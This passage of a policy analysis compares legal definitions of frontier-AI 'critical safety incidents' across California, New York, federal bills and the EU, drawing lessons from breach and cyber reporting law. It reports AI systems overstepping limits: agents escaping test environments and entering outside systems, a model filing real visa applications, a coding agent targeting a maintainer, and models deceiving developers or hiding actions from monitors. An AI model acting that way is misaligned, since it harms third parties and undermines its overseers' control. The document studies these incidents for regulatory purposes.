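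Many governments have yet to make the choice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) covered 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its definition of an AI incident includes events that lead, even indirectly, to harms such as injury, lost property, violated rights or disrupted critical infrastructure. This list of harms is close to the EU's and OECD's. A research report has no reporting pipeline behind it, so this is another case of definitions resembling one another without pressure from company processes.

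### Do the 2026 federal bills reuse "critical safety incident"?

Two federal proposals from 2026 use California's term, and a third has its own list of reportable events. Under the earlier of the two, the draft Great American AI Act, frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft closely follows the state laws, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's definition as broader than the states' in some respects and narrower in others.

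Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill's exclusions from catastrophic risk, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), are almost word for word those of SB 53. The office's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gives a definition of a critical safety incident that has the same four kinds of incident as California's but fewer conditions.

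| Kind of incident | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as summarized by Trahan's office |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or copying of them | Death or bodily injury must result | No harm required |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The risk must materialize | The same |
| Loss of control | Must cause death or bodily injury | No harm required |
| Deception of the developer | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same |

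The bill would make a theft of model weights reportable even if it hurt nobody, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have done. Its loss-of-control clause is broader than the one in either version of California's bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary by a non-lawyer, suggests that any model that breaks out of its test environment would qualify. That would depend on how officials and courts understood "loss of control", but the Hugging Face attack would clearly be much easier to bring within this definition than within California's.

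The FRONTIER Act reuses the parts of SB 53's definition that shape a company's monitoring, but changes a condition that mainly affects how many reports officials receive. A developer with a process for SB 53 already has to detect thefts, loss of control and deception. Under the bill, it could use the same categories and would no longer have to find out whether a theft had led to an injury. It would send more reports but might spend less time classifying each event.

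Lobbying for a weaker law can't explain that change. Pressure for uniform rules might explain the familiar structure. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, praised the bill for its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" and contrasted these with a patchwork of fifty state laws. But a drafter who took SB 53 and deleted what seemed to be its worst limitations would have produced the same text without hearing from any company.

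Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, departs much further from California. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, as well as safety incidents, to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. One clause in the bill's text (Office of Rep. Moran, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026) covers near misses in which luck or someone else's actions, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. The Secretary could add other events by regulation. PolicyRisk's *HR9477* gives the deadline as seven days after a developer knows, or reasonably believes, that an incident has happened.

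Moran wrote a new definition when SB 53 had been in force for almost six months, so existing reporting processes don't prevent lawmakers from writing new definitions. But neither his bill nor the FRONTIER Act has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act still awaiting committee action in September. Congress could still narrow either definition, as California's legislature narrowed SB 53's shortly before passing it.

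### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Documents from the negotiations would be the most direct evidence. A letter from a developer to Hochul's office, sent before her December proposal and explaining what a second incident definition would cost, would support the argument's third step. Drafts showing that her staff had chosen SB 53 before hearing from companies would support plain copying. Either would be hard to obtain. New York doesn't disclose the details of these negotiations. In California, Senator Wiener didn't respond to a San Francisco Public Press request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release them.

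Developers could provide evidence about compliance costs by publishing how many hours staff spend assessing an event under the states' shared definition and how many more the EU's definition adds. These costs would be a weak reason for a legislature to give up its preferred wording if the EU assessment usually took an afternoon, but a much stronger one if it required new monitoring systems.

If California made every theft of model weights reportable, developers' responses would show whether they care more about uniform definitions or about filing fewer reports. A developer concerned mainly about running one process should ask New York to make the same change, even though it would then have to send New York more reports. A developer that defended New York's narrower wording would be showing that filing fewer reports mattered more to it.

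The FRONTIER Act could provide a similar test if Congress amended it to replace the states' reporting duties. Developers would then have a single American definition, whatever its wording. If they still campaigned to restore the injury conditions, their reason could not be to avoid different rules in different states. Developers' comments on the bill would be useful evidence even if the bill never passed.

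South Korea may offer a cleaner comparison, because American preemption and New York's bargaining have no direct effect there. Its government has been consulting on a draft notice for operators of high-performance AI above a computing threshold, which Schwab and colleagues think could fill part of the country's reporting gap. If developers asked for California's or the EU's incident definition and officials then adopted it in the final notice, giving compatibility as their reason, that would be good evidence that shared reporting processes create pressure to reuse definitions. If officials had chosen the wording before developers commented, copying would be the better explanation.

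## What happened to shared definitions in data-breach and cyber incident law?

Most US states copied California's definition of personal information into their data-breach laws, then widened it at different times and in different ways. In cyber incident law, US federal agencies and the EU have worked toward common forms and filing channels, but companies still have to apply each law's own definition. Both bodies of law are older than frontier AI law, and under both a company may have to report one event to many authorities, so they offer a longer record for judging whether companies' shared reporting processes lead lawmakers to reuse definitions.

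### How California's breach definition spread

A data-breach notification law requires a company to tell people when someone has gained unauthorized access to their personal information. California enacted the first such state law in 2002, and it took effect in 2003. Alabama was the last state to follow, in 2018, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The District of Columbia and three territories also have these laws, bringing the total to 54.

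The definition of personal information largely determines which breaches count. According to *California's Data Breach Laws*, a summary by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, the core of the state's definition is a person's first name or first initial and last name, together with an unencrypted item such as a Social Security number, driver's license number or account number. *State Data Security Breach Notification Laws* (2025), a chart by the law firm Mintz, gives nearly the same formula as the general definition in most state statutes. That many legislatures are unlikely to have come up with "first name or first initial and last name" independently. Bingisser's *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (2008) also found that most of the state laws followed California's model.

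The copying happened quickly. More than half the states passed breach laws after a 2005 breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data. Hamilton (2025), in a study of state breach laws up to 2018, counts 32 states that adopted one in 2005 and 2006, and 43 that had done so by the end of 2008.

This sequence fits the argument about shared processes better than New York's adoption of SB 53's definition does. California's breach law had been in force for about two years when most other states began to act, so companies could already have built a process around it and asked for the same definition elsewhere. But the speed also suggests that legislatures wanted to respond to a well-known breach and copied California's finished text. Bingisser connects the wave of laws to ChoicePoint, which explains their timing but not whether companies influenced the wording.

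### How the states diverged

Wisconsin and Nebraska departed early from California's model. Both passed laws in 2006 that covered biometric data, such as fingerprints, which California's core definition did not mention. Wisconsin also included DNA and set a fixed number of days for notifying people, while most early laws used phrases such as "without unreasonable delay".

The table compares the states' original laws, as Hamilton counts them, with the laws as they stood on 1 January 2026. The 2026 figures come from *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by the consumer privacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, and include the District of Columbia. The two studies may classify some laws differently, so small changes in the numbers mean little.

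| Feature of the law | Original laws of 43 states, 2002–2008 | Original laws of 7 states, 2009–2018 | All 51 jurisdictions, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers biometric data | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Covers medical information | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Sets a fixed number of days for notifying people | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Hamilton also tested whether states that legislated later wrote stricter laws, by counting how many of these three features each original law had. On average, laws had about 23 percent more of the features for each year later they were adopted. This is a narrow measure of strictness, and only ten states' original laws had any of the three features, but the trend is in the same direction as in the simpler counts.

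Much of the widening came through amendments. Hamilton found that 35 states had changed the content of their laws by 2018, including their definitions of personal information and of a breach. States are still amending their laws; Mintz reports that Oklahoma has added biometric identifiers and electronic account credentials to its definition. Other differences remain, such as whether the law covers paper records, which it does in only nine states.

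Deadlines vary too. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse lists five states that allow 30 days, ten that allow 45 and five that allow 60. The other 31 jurisdictions set no number. California, which supplied the original model for these laws, was among them until its 30-day deadline took effect in January 2026. Colorado and Florida already had 30-day deadlines by 2018.

Suppose a chain of gyms loses an unencrypted file containing the names and fingerprints of customers in every state. The chain would have to work out which laws treat that combination as personal information, and 22 states explicitly include biometric data. If the file also contained Social Security numbers, the definition that most states share would cover it, and the chain would mainly have to work out the deadlines and what each notice must say. It could avoid some of this analysis by notifying everyone by the earliest deadline,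 but it would alarm some customers whom no law required it to tell.

Companies' shared processes may have helped to spread the common core, but they didn't stop legislatures from adding to it. This record also doesn't support the prediction that lawmakers will keep definitions more uniform than deadlines. By 2026, about as many jurisdictions covered biometric or medical information as had fixed deadlines. The additions left the original list in place, so companies never had to discard their existing processes.

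Many states reduced duplication another way, by exempting organizations already subject to federal privacy laws. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 42 jurisdictions exempt financial institutions that comply with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, and 33 exempt organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. SB 53's clause on federal alternatives follows a similar principle. Such exemptions can reduce what the public learns, because 21 states have public portals for breach notifications, while federal banking regulators don't publish the ones they receive.

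### The 2023 federal count of cyber incident rules

Cyber incident reporting laws cover attacks on computer systems, whether or not anyone obtains personal information. In the United States, Congress and individual agencies created many of these reporting requirements separately for banks, power companies, defense contractors and others. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a council to coordinate them.

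DHS published the resulting report in September 2023 with input from 33 departments and agencies. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023), a law-firm summary, gives the report's count as 45 requirements in effect at 22 agencies and seven more proposed. In the financial sector alone, eight agencies had rules. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), another law-firm summary, reports that deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days.

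The rules also differed on what to report. TechTarget quotes the department's finding that agencies had "employed different language to define reportable cyber incidents". Some of these differences are justified. A securities regulator wants to know about an attack that would matter to investors, even if it poses no danger to other companies. A cybersecurity agency may care more about a minor intrusion if the attackers could use the same method against a hospital.

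DHS recommended that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable cyber incident and a standard 72-hour deadline. It also recommended a common form, Federal News Network reported. The recommendations on the definition and the timeline applied only "wherever practicable", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Record's *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal* says the department also asked Congress to remove legal barriers to harmonization and to provide authority and funding for the work. DHS therefore could not make other agencies use its model.

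Concern about companies' reporting burdens clearly influenced this effort. Rob Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the council, said agencies should get the information they need without "creating duplicative burdens on victim companies". This is the closest parallel to the third step of the argument about AI laws, in which lawmakers hear that a second definition is expensive. The council recommended a common definition, but agencies still had to act on it.

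### The federal rule that is still under review

CIRCIA also requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, to write a reporting rule for critical infrastructure. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, companies would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

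CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for its final cyber incident reporting rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) describes four days of public meetings in June that drew more than 1,200 participants. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still pending on 11 November, that CISA had not published the final text and that the mandatory duties were not in force.

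MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that many comments on CISA's proposed rule asked for better alignment with other federal requirements, clearer terms and a smaller burden. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds the objection that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. As with state AI laws, calls for uniform rules came with calls for narrower ones, so it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

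The proposal would again address duplicate reporting mainly by accepting a substitute report. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a company would not have to report to CISA if it had reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The two agencies could then keep different definitions, but the company would still have to check whether its other report qualified.

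CISA has made more progress on reporting forms. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed questionnaire. It uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, so that analysts can compare reports and connect related attacks. Most organizations that fill it in do so voluntarily. It gives them a common way to describe an incident but doesn't change which incidents any law requires them to report.

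The 72-hour deadline has spread further than any one definition. It appears in CIRCIA, the EU's data protection law, DFS's cybersecurity regulation and the RAISE Act. In 2022, CIRCIA combined it with a reasonable belief standard, and two years later California's legislature passed SB 1047 with the same combination. The match doesn't prove that SB 1047's drafters copied CIRCIA, but it shows that lawmakers can agree on a familiar deadline while disagreeing about what companies should report.

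### The EU's plan for a single entry point

In the EU, a hospital that loses patient records in a cyberattack may have to report under both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and NIS2, a directive on network security. Financial companies report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed one online entry point for these and several other reporting duties. The proposal is in a part of the Digital Omnibus that is still under negotiation and is separate from the amendments to the AI Act.

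The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarizes the principle as "report once, share many". A company would submit its information through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass it to the authorities entitled to receive it. But the underlying duties would stay largely the same. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, NIS2 would keep its existing triggers, required contents and deadlines. The hospital would use one portal but still have to decide whether the attack met each law's test.

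DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a trade association's position paper, asks for one template and aligned timelines in addition to the portal. It also asks the EU to add the AI Act to the portal, and Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* confirms that the proposal left AI incidents out. If the EU accepted that request, only the reporting channel would change, and a developer would still have to apply Article 3(49) to decide whether it had a serious incident.

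Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states objected even to the common channel. They considered an EU-level entry point too complex and feared that it could endanger information systems and national security. The security objection has some force, because a portal that collected reports about weaknesses in hospitals, banks and power companies across Europe would be an attractive target for attackers.

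The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' joint position on 21 October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), that position would have each member state set up its own entry point for reports under the different EU laws, supported by an EU information point. An earlier Council paper describes such a point as a public website that maps companies' reporting duties and links to the right authority. A company whose incident affected three countries might therefore still have to use three entry points.

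The Council would also change the GDPR so that companies report a personal data breach to the authorities only if it is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. This would reduce the number of reports, but the GDPR's test would differ from those in NIS2 and DORA. The Council still has to agree a final text with the European Parliament, so the central portal could return.

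Either design still allows common templates. A February 2026 working paper from the Council of the EU stresses their importance for NIS2 and suggests aligning them with the GDPR and DORA "to the extent possible". So far, the companies' wish to report once has led the EU toward common forms and perhaps common channels, but not toward a common definition.

### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

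Far more organizations report under these older laws. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 entities, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. Having so few developers could strengthen pressure for a common AI definition, because a governor's staff could speak to every major developer in a day, and each developer can afford to lobby in every state that considers a bill. Retailers and hospitals are much harder to organize and don't all want the same thing.

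Frontier AI also has far fewer events than data-breach law. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has collected more than 85,000 breach notifications since 2005. A company that regularly handles breaches saves time on each one if the states share a definition. A developer that reports an AI incident once every few years would save little time on filing, so most of its savings would have to come from monitoring its models for fewer kinds of event.

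A large public record also helps people outside government find weaknesses in a law. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only about 10 percent of California notifications from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day deadline, counting only those that gave both dates needed to measure the delay. The group supported the bill that introduced such a deadline. Nobody could make a similar calculation for critical safety incidents, because there are too few of them and the reports are confidential. Lawmakers may have to rely on a few well-known cases, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The ChoicePoint breach suggests that one such case can prompt many new laws, but the definitions in those laws may not be good.

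The harms from AI are also less settled than those from data breaches. By 2002 lawmakers knew that a thief could misuse a stolen Social Security number, so they could define a breach largely by listing types of data. A company can check a stolen file against that list in an afternoon, but applying the states' deception clause takes longer.

Because of this difference, states may widen their definitions of an AI incident less freely than they widened their breach laws. When a legislature adds fingerprints to the data its breach law covers, a company can search its files for one more type of data. A new kind of AI incident can require new monitoring, so developers would have more reason to resist a new definition than companies had to resist changes to breach laws.

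Silvers's argument for reducing paperwork is also weaker here. A company that reports a data breach or a cyberattack is usually the victim, and filling out forms takes time away from its recovery. A frontier developer may be reporting harm that its model caused to someone else, so lawmakers may have less sympathy for its wish to avoid a second definition.

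## How could the shared definition be changed?

California and New York would each have to pass a new law to change what counts as a critical safety incident. In November 2026, California officials recommended that developers report any loss of control of a model, even if it hurt nobody. The state legislature has not yet acted on the recommendation. If only California adopts it, the two states will no longer share a definition.

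### Should the states keep one definition?

Few companies train frontier models, so each state will probably receive only a handful of reports. Officials can pool them more easily if both states count the same events. Sidhu and colleagues found that inconsistent definitions and reporting practices make AI incidents harder to compare and learn from. They accept that researchers can usefully sort the same incident in several ways, such as by cause or harm, but argue that lawmakers must eventually reconcile conflicting legal definitions, because a legal definition determines what companies have to do.

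However, a shared definition makes only the reported events comparable. If it excludes almost everything that happens, California's and New York's records will match but contain almost nothing. The states could also make their records comparable by asking developers for the same facts. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. A common form would help create that record even if the definitions differed, though not for events that only one state required developers to report.

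A shared definition also lets a developer's lawyers classify each event only once, which saves time and avoids some mistakes. But most of the time spent classifying goes into vague conditions, such as whether deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and sharing a definition doesn't make them clearer. Developers might report faster under two different but simple definitions, and a mistake about one wouldn't affect how they apply the other.

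The main objection to a shared definition is that both states have the same gaps. If Cal OES was right that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable, the RAISE Act would not have covered it either. If New York had kept its June 2025 definition, it might have received a report and shared it with California. Supporters of a shared definition can reply that the problem is the wording, and that New York can copy a correction as easily as it copied the original. But New York's legislature would still have to pass the correction, and states that copied California's data-breach definition amended it years apart.

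While jurisdictions share a definition, they also can't learn whether a broader one would give officials useful warnings or overwhelm them with trivial reports. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but a definition that hardly any event meets will produce very little evidence.

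The best argument against letting states try different definitions is that the EU already uses a different one, and that incidents are so rare that one state's experiment would teach lawmakers little. This is less convincing for near misses, which are more common than the disasters they resemble. It seems better for the states to share a core definition and let each add to it. Developers could use one process for the core, and other states could see from each addition how many reports to expect.

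### What can officials change without a new law?

| Regime | Without new legislation | Only with new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES can add questions to its form or designate an equivalent or stricter federal rule | The four kinds of critical safety incident |
| New York | DFS can explain undefined terms and perhaps ask for more information | The same four kinds |
| European Union | The Commission can issue guidance, and the AI Office can arrange a revision of the Code | Article 3(49) |

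SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions each year and recommend whether to update them. Its first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, must cover "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In AGORA's copy of the law, the review does not include "critical safety incident".

The review could still affect incident reporting by changing which models the law covers. The department must take into account thresholds in federal rules and international standards, and aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. If the model's training took less than 10^26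 operations, its developer wouldn't have to report the worm under either state law, however broadly lawmakers defined an incident.

Cal OES can designate a stricter federal rule, but this is only a limited way around California's definition, because a company that wanted to report less could keep using California's.

New York's DFS has more freedom because it has general rulemaking authority. An agency ordinarily can't use such authority to replace a statutory definition, but it can explain terms that the statute leaves undefined. DFS might say, for example, that a developer has lost control of a model once the model reaches the internet from a supposedly isolated test. Even then, the developer would have to report the event only if it caused death or bodily injury.

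It is less clear whether DFS could require near-miss reports through a separate reporting requirement. The Act allows DFS's office to consider extra reporting requirements, and DFS could argue that these include a periodic list of escapes and thefts that hurt nobody. A developer could object that lawmakers gave up a broader definition in the December 2025 negotiations, and that an agency shouldn't restore it. That objection seems strong against a new duty to report every near miss within 72 hours, but weaker against adding a few questions to a form developers already submit. From 2028, the office can also use its annual report to recommend amendments to the Act, including a new incident definition.

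In the EU, changing Article 3(49) would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Code is easier to revise. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes of practice, particularly as new standards emerge. A revised Code could include a commitment to report near misses as a separate category. It couldn't make a near miss a "serious incident", because the Act's definition prevails. Companies could also decline to sign it.

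### California's November plan

On 18 September, Governor Newsom directed two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. He asked how the state could require reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's break-ins, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says the 85-page plan would extend disclosure to loss-of-control events such as the attack on Hugging Face. Cal OES had told legislators in August that SB 53 did not cover that attack.

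In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that argues for the plan, Wiblin says developers would have to report any loss of control "whether or not anyone was hurt". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, a day less than New York allows.

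These two changes partly support each other. Developers could report sooner if they didn't first have to find out whether an escaped agent had injured anyone. But 48 hours would be very short for the deception clause if its condition about catastrophic risk remained. The legislature would also have to define "loss of control", because without the injury requirement, a developer's duty to report would depend on that term alone. An agent that runs for ten seconds after an engineer presses "stop" might have a software fault, or it might be resisting shutdown. If the legislature removed the injury requirement only from the loss-of-control clause, developers would still not have to report a harmless theft of model weights.

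The plan is not binding and needs the legislature's approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December. At an oversight hearing in October, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package for the next session (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). According to Wiblin, Becerra named incident reporting among the parts of the plan he welcomed.

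When a new law takes effect depends on how the legislature passes it. Wiblin explains that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect when the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so they could pass one without Republican votes if few of their own members objected. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

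If California broadens its definition before New York does, a developer whose agent escapes without hurting anyone may have to report only to Cal OES. SB 53 does not clearly permit Cal OES to pass the report to DFS, so California would have the broader definition but be less able than New York to share reports.

### Federal proposals and the problem of investigation

The two federal bills from the summer, the FRONTIER Act and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover some events that cause no harm, but neither has become law. Since then the White House has begun building its own reporting process. Hoefer reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in October, told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag "breaches, hacks,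 and other incidents". A day later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for handling incidents during training. Those practices are voluntary, and the task force's instruction is not legally equivalent to a statute.

Hoefer's main example shows how minor these events can be. In tests in May and August, an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in all. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

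A broader definition wouldn't ensure that anyone learned why a model misbehaved. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, even after a company has notified the authorities. A new definition in California wouldn't by itself give Cal OES the power to demand further answers.

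### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out to learn which kinds of AI incident reporting criteria tend to miss. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, drawing on existing AI rules and on fields such as public health and finance. An assessor works through these questions in order:

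1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the event involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Has it caused a recognized kind of harm, at one of the top two levels of a severity scale?
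6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

A "yes" to the third question leads to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking at which point each would have been escalated and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available to the developer, to find where the result would change. The original incidents produced these results:

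- **Escalate:** a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude; mass production of sexualized deepfakes with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; and the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation.
- **Alert**, meaning that other countries should have the information: a database left open to intruders, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
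- **Discard:** an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part; military targeting systems; and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The criteria worked best on severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well when many small harms added up. Grok users produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, but one image might score only 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but a single conversation usually can't show whether the chatbot caused a person's condition.

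The fourth criterion let assessors treat each of these patterns as one incident, and both were escalated. But the severity scale did not clearly support escalation. Neither case reached Level 4 in any single category, because the scale has no good measure of distress or loss of dignity and no way to combine several Level 3 scores. The escalations seem to have depended partly on the assessors' judgment.

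In the exposed database case, researchers reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens in under three minutes. The actual harm was low, but misuse of the tokens could have been severe, and this danger showed up only in the answer to the near-miss question. The study classed the coding agent's case as loss of control. Loss of the developer's control was supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but the case resulted only in an alert. If trained assessors don't treat such a case as an automatic trigger, developers may disagree even more about which events count under California's plan.

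Gomez and colleagues also compared the criteria with existing laws, and they criticize SB 53 and the AI Act for usually requiring harm before a developer has to report. They propose reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

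The paper quotes SB 53's whistleblower definition instead of its narrower reporting definition, so the gap is wider than the paper suggests.

The study tested its own framework on only ten cases and did not apply the state or EU definitions to all of them. Other assessors might have reached different results. None of the cases involves an escape from a test environment, the kind of event that has since caused the most concern in California. The study gives good reasons to add a few automatic triggers, but little evidence of how many reports they would produce. For continuous harms such as psychological distress, Gomez and colleagues recommend tracking how common the harm is and reporting abnormal increases, which would require a system separate from incident reporting.

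### A sample near-miss clause

The following wording could become a fifth kind of critical safety incident in both states:

> (5) Either of the following, even if no harm results and even if it occurs during training or an evaluation: (A) unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights out of the frontier developer's secure storage; or (B) a frontier model gaining access to another person's computer system without that person's permission, where nobody directed the model to access that system.

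Part (A) restores much of the language on theft from the July 2025 version of California's bill. Part (B) covers agents that break into other organizations' systems, including during hacking tests. It excludes cases where criminals direct a model to attack a chosen target, because reports of every such crime could overwhelm officials. Neither part requires the developer to estimate catastrophic risk or trace the cause of an injury.

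Putting the clause inside the existing definition would also extend the 24-hour rule to thefts of model weights that put lives in imminent danger, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

The table shows the effect on the five invented events discussed earlier.

| Event | Under the present state definition | With the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
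| Escaped agent leads to a patient's death | Reportable if loss of control caused the death | Reportable earlier if the agent first broke into the hospital's systems |
| Model hides its actions from monitoring | Reportable if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No change |
| $200 million fraud | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the model broke into a system that nobody told it to enter |
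| Discriminatory hiring tool | Not reportable | No change |

The clause adds only the theft outright. It could also drop the risk condition for deception, but developers might then have to report a coding assistant that hides a skipped safety check. The discrimination case doesn't belong in a near-miss clause because it involves actual harm, of a kind the state laws don't address.

Among the real events of 2026, the clause would have covered Anthropic's entries into three companies' systems and the attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't have covered the visa applications, because anyone can open a public web form. The boundary would need more work, because a model that ignores a website's terms of use while collecting public pages has arguably gone where it lacked permission. Lawmakers might want to limit part (B) to getting past a password or another security barrier.

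*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If that number is a guide, part (B) might produce dozens of reports a year, although better safeguards could reduce the number and better monitoring could raise it. Reports might also surge at first. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

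An agency with a few trained reviewers could manage dozens of short reports, but Cal OES must review every report from a developer, including one about a model that guessed the password of a forgotten test server. The Carnegie report lists how to triage incident information among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. One of its contributors, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Letting developers combine similar incidents in one report, as the Code does, would reduce paperwork and help officials notice repeated failures.
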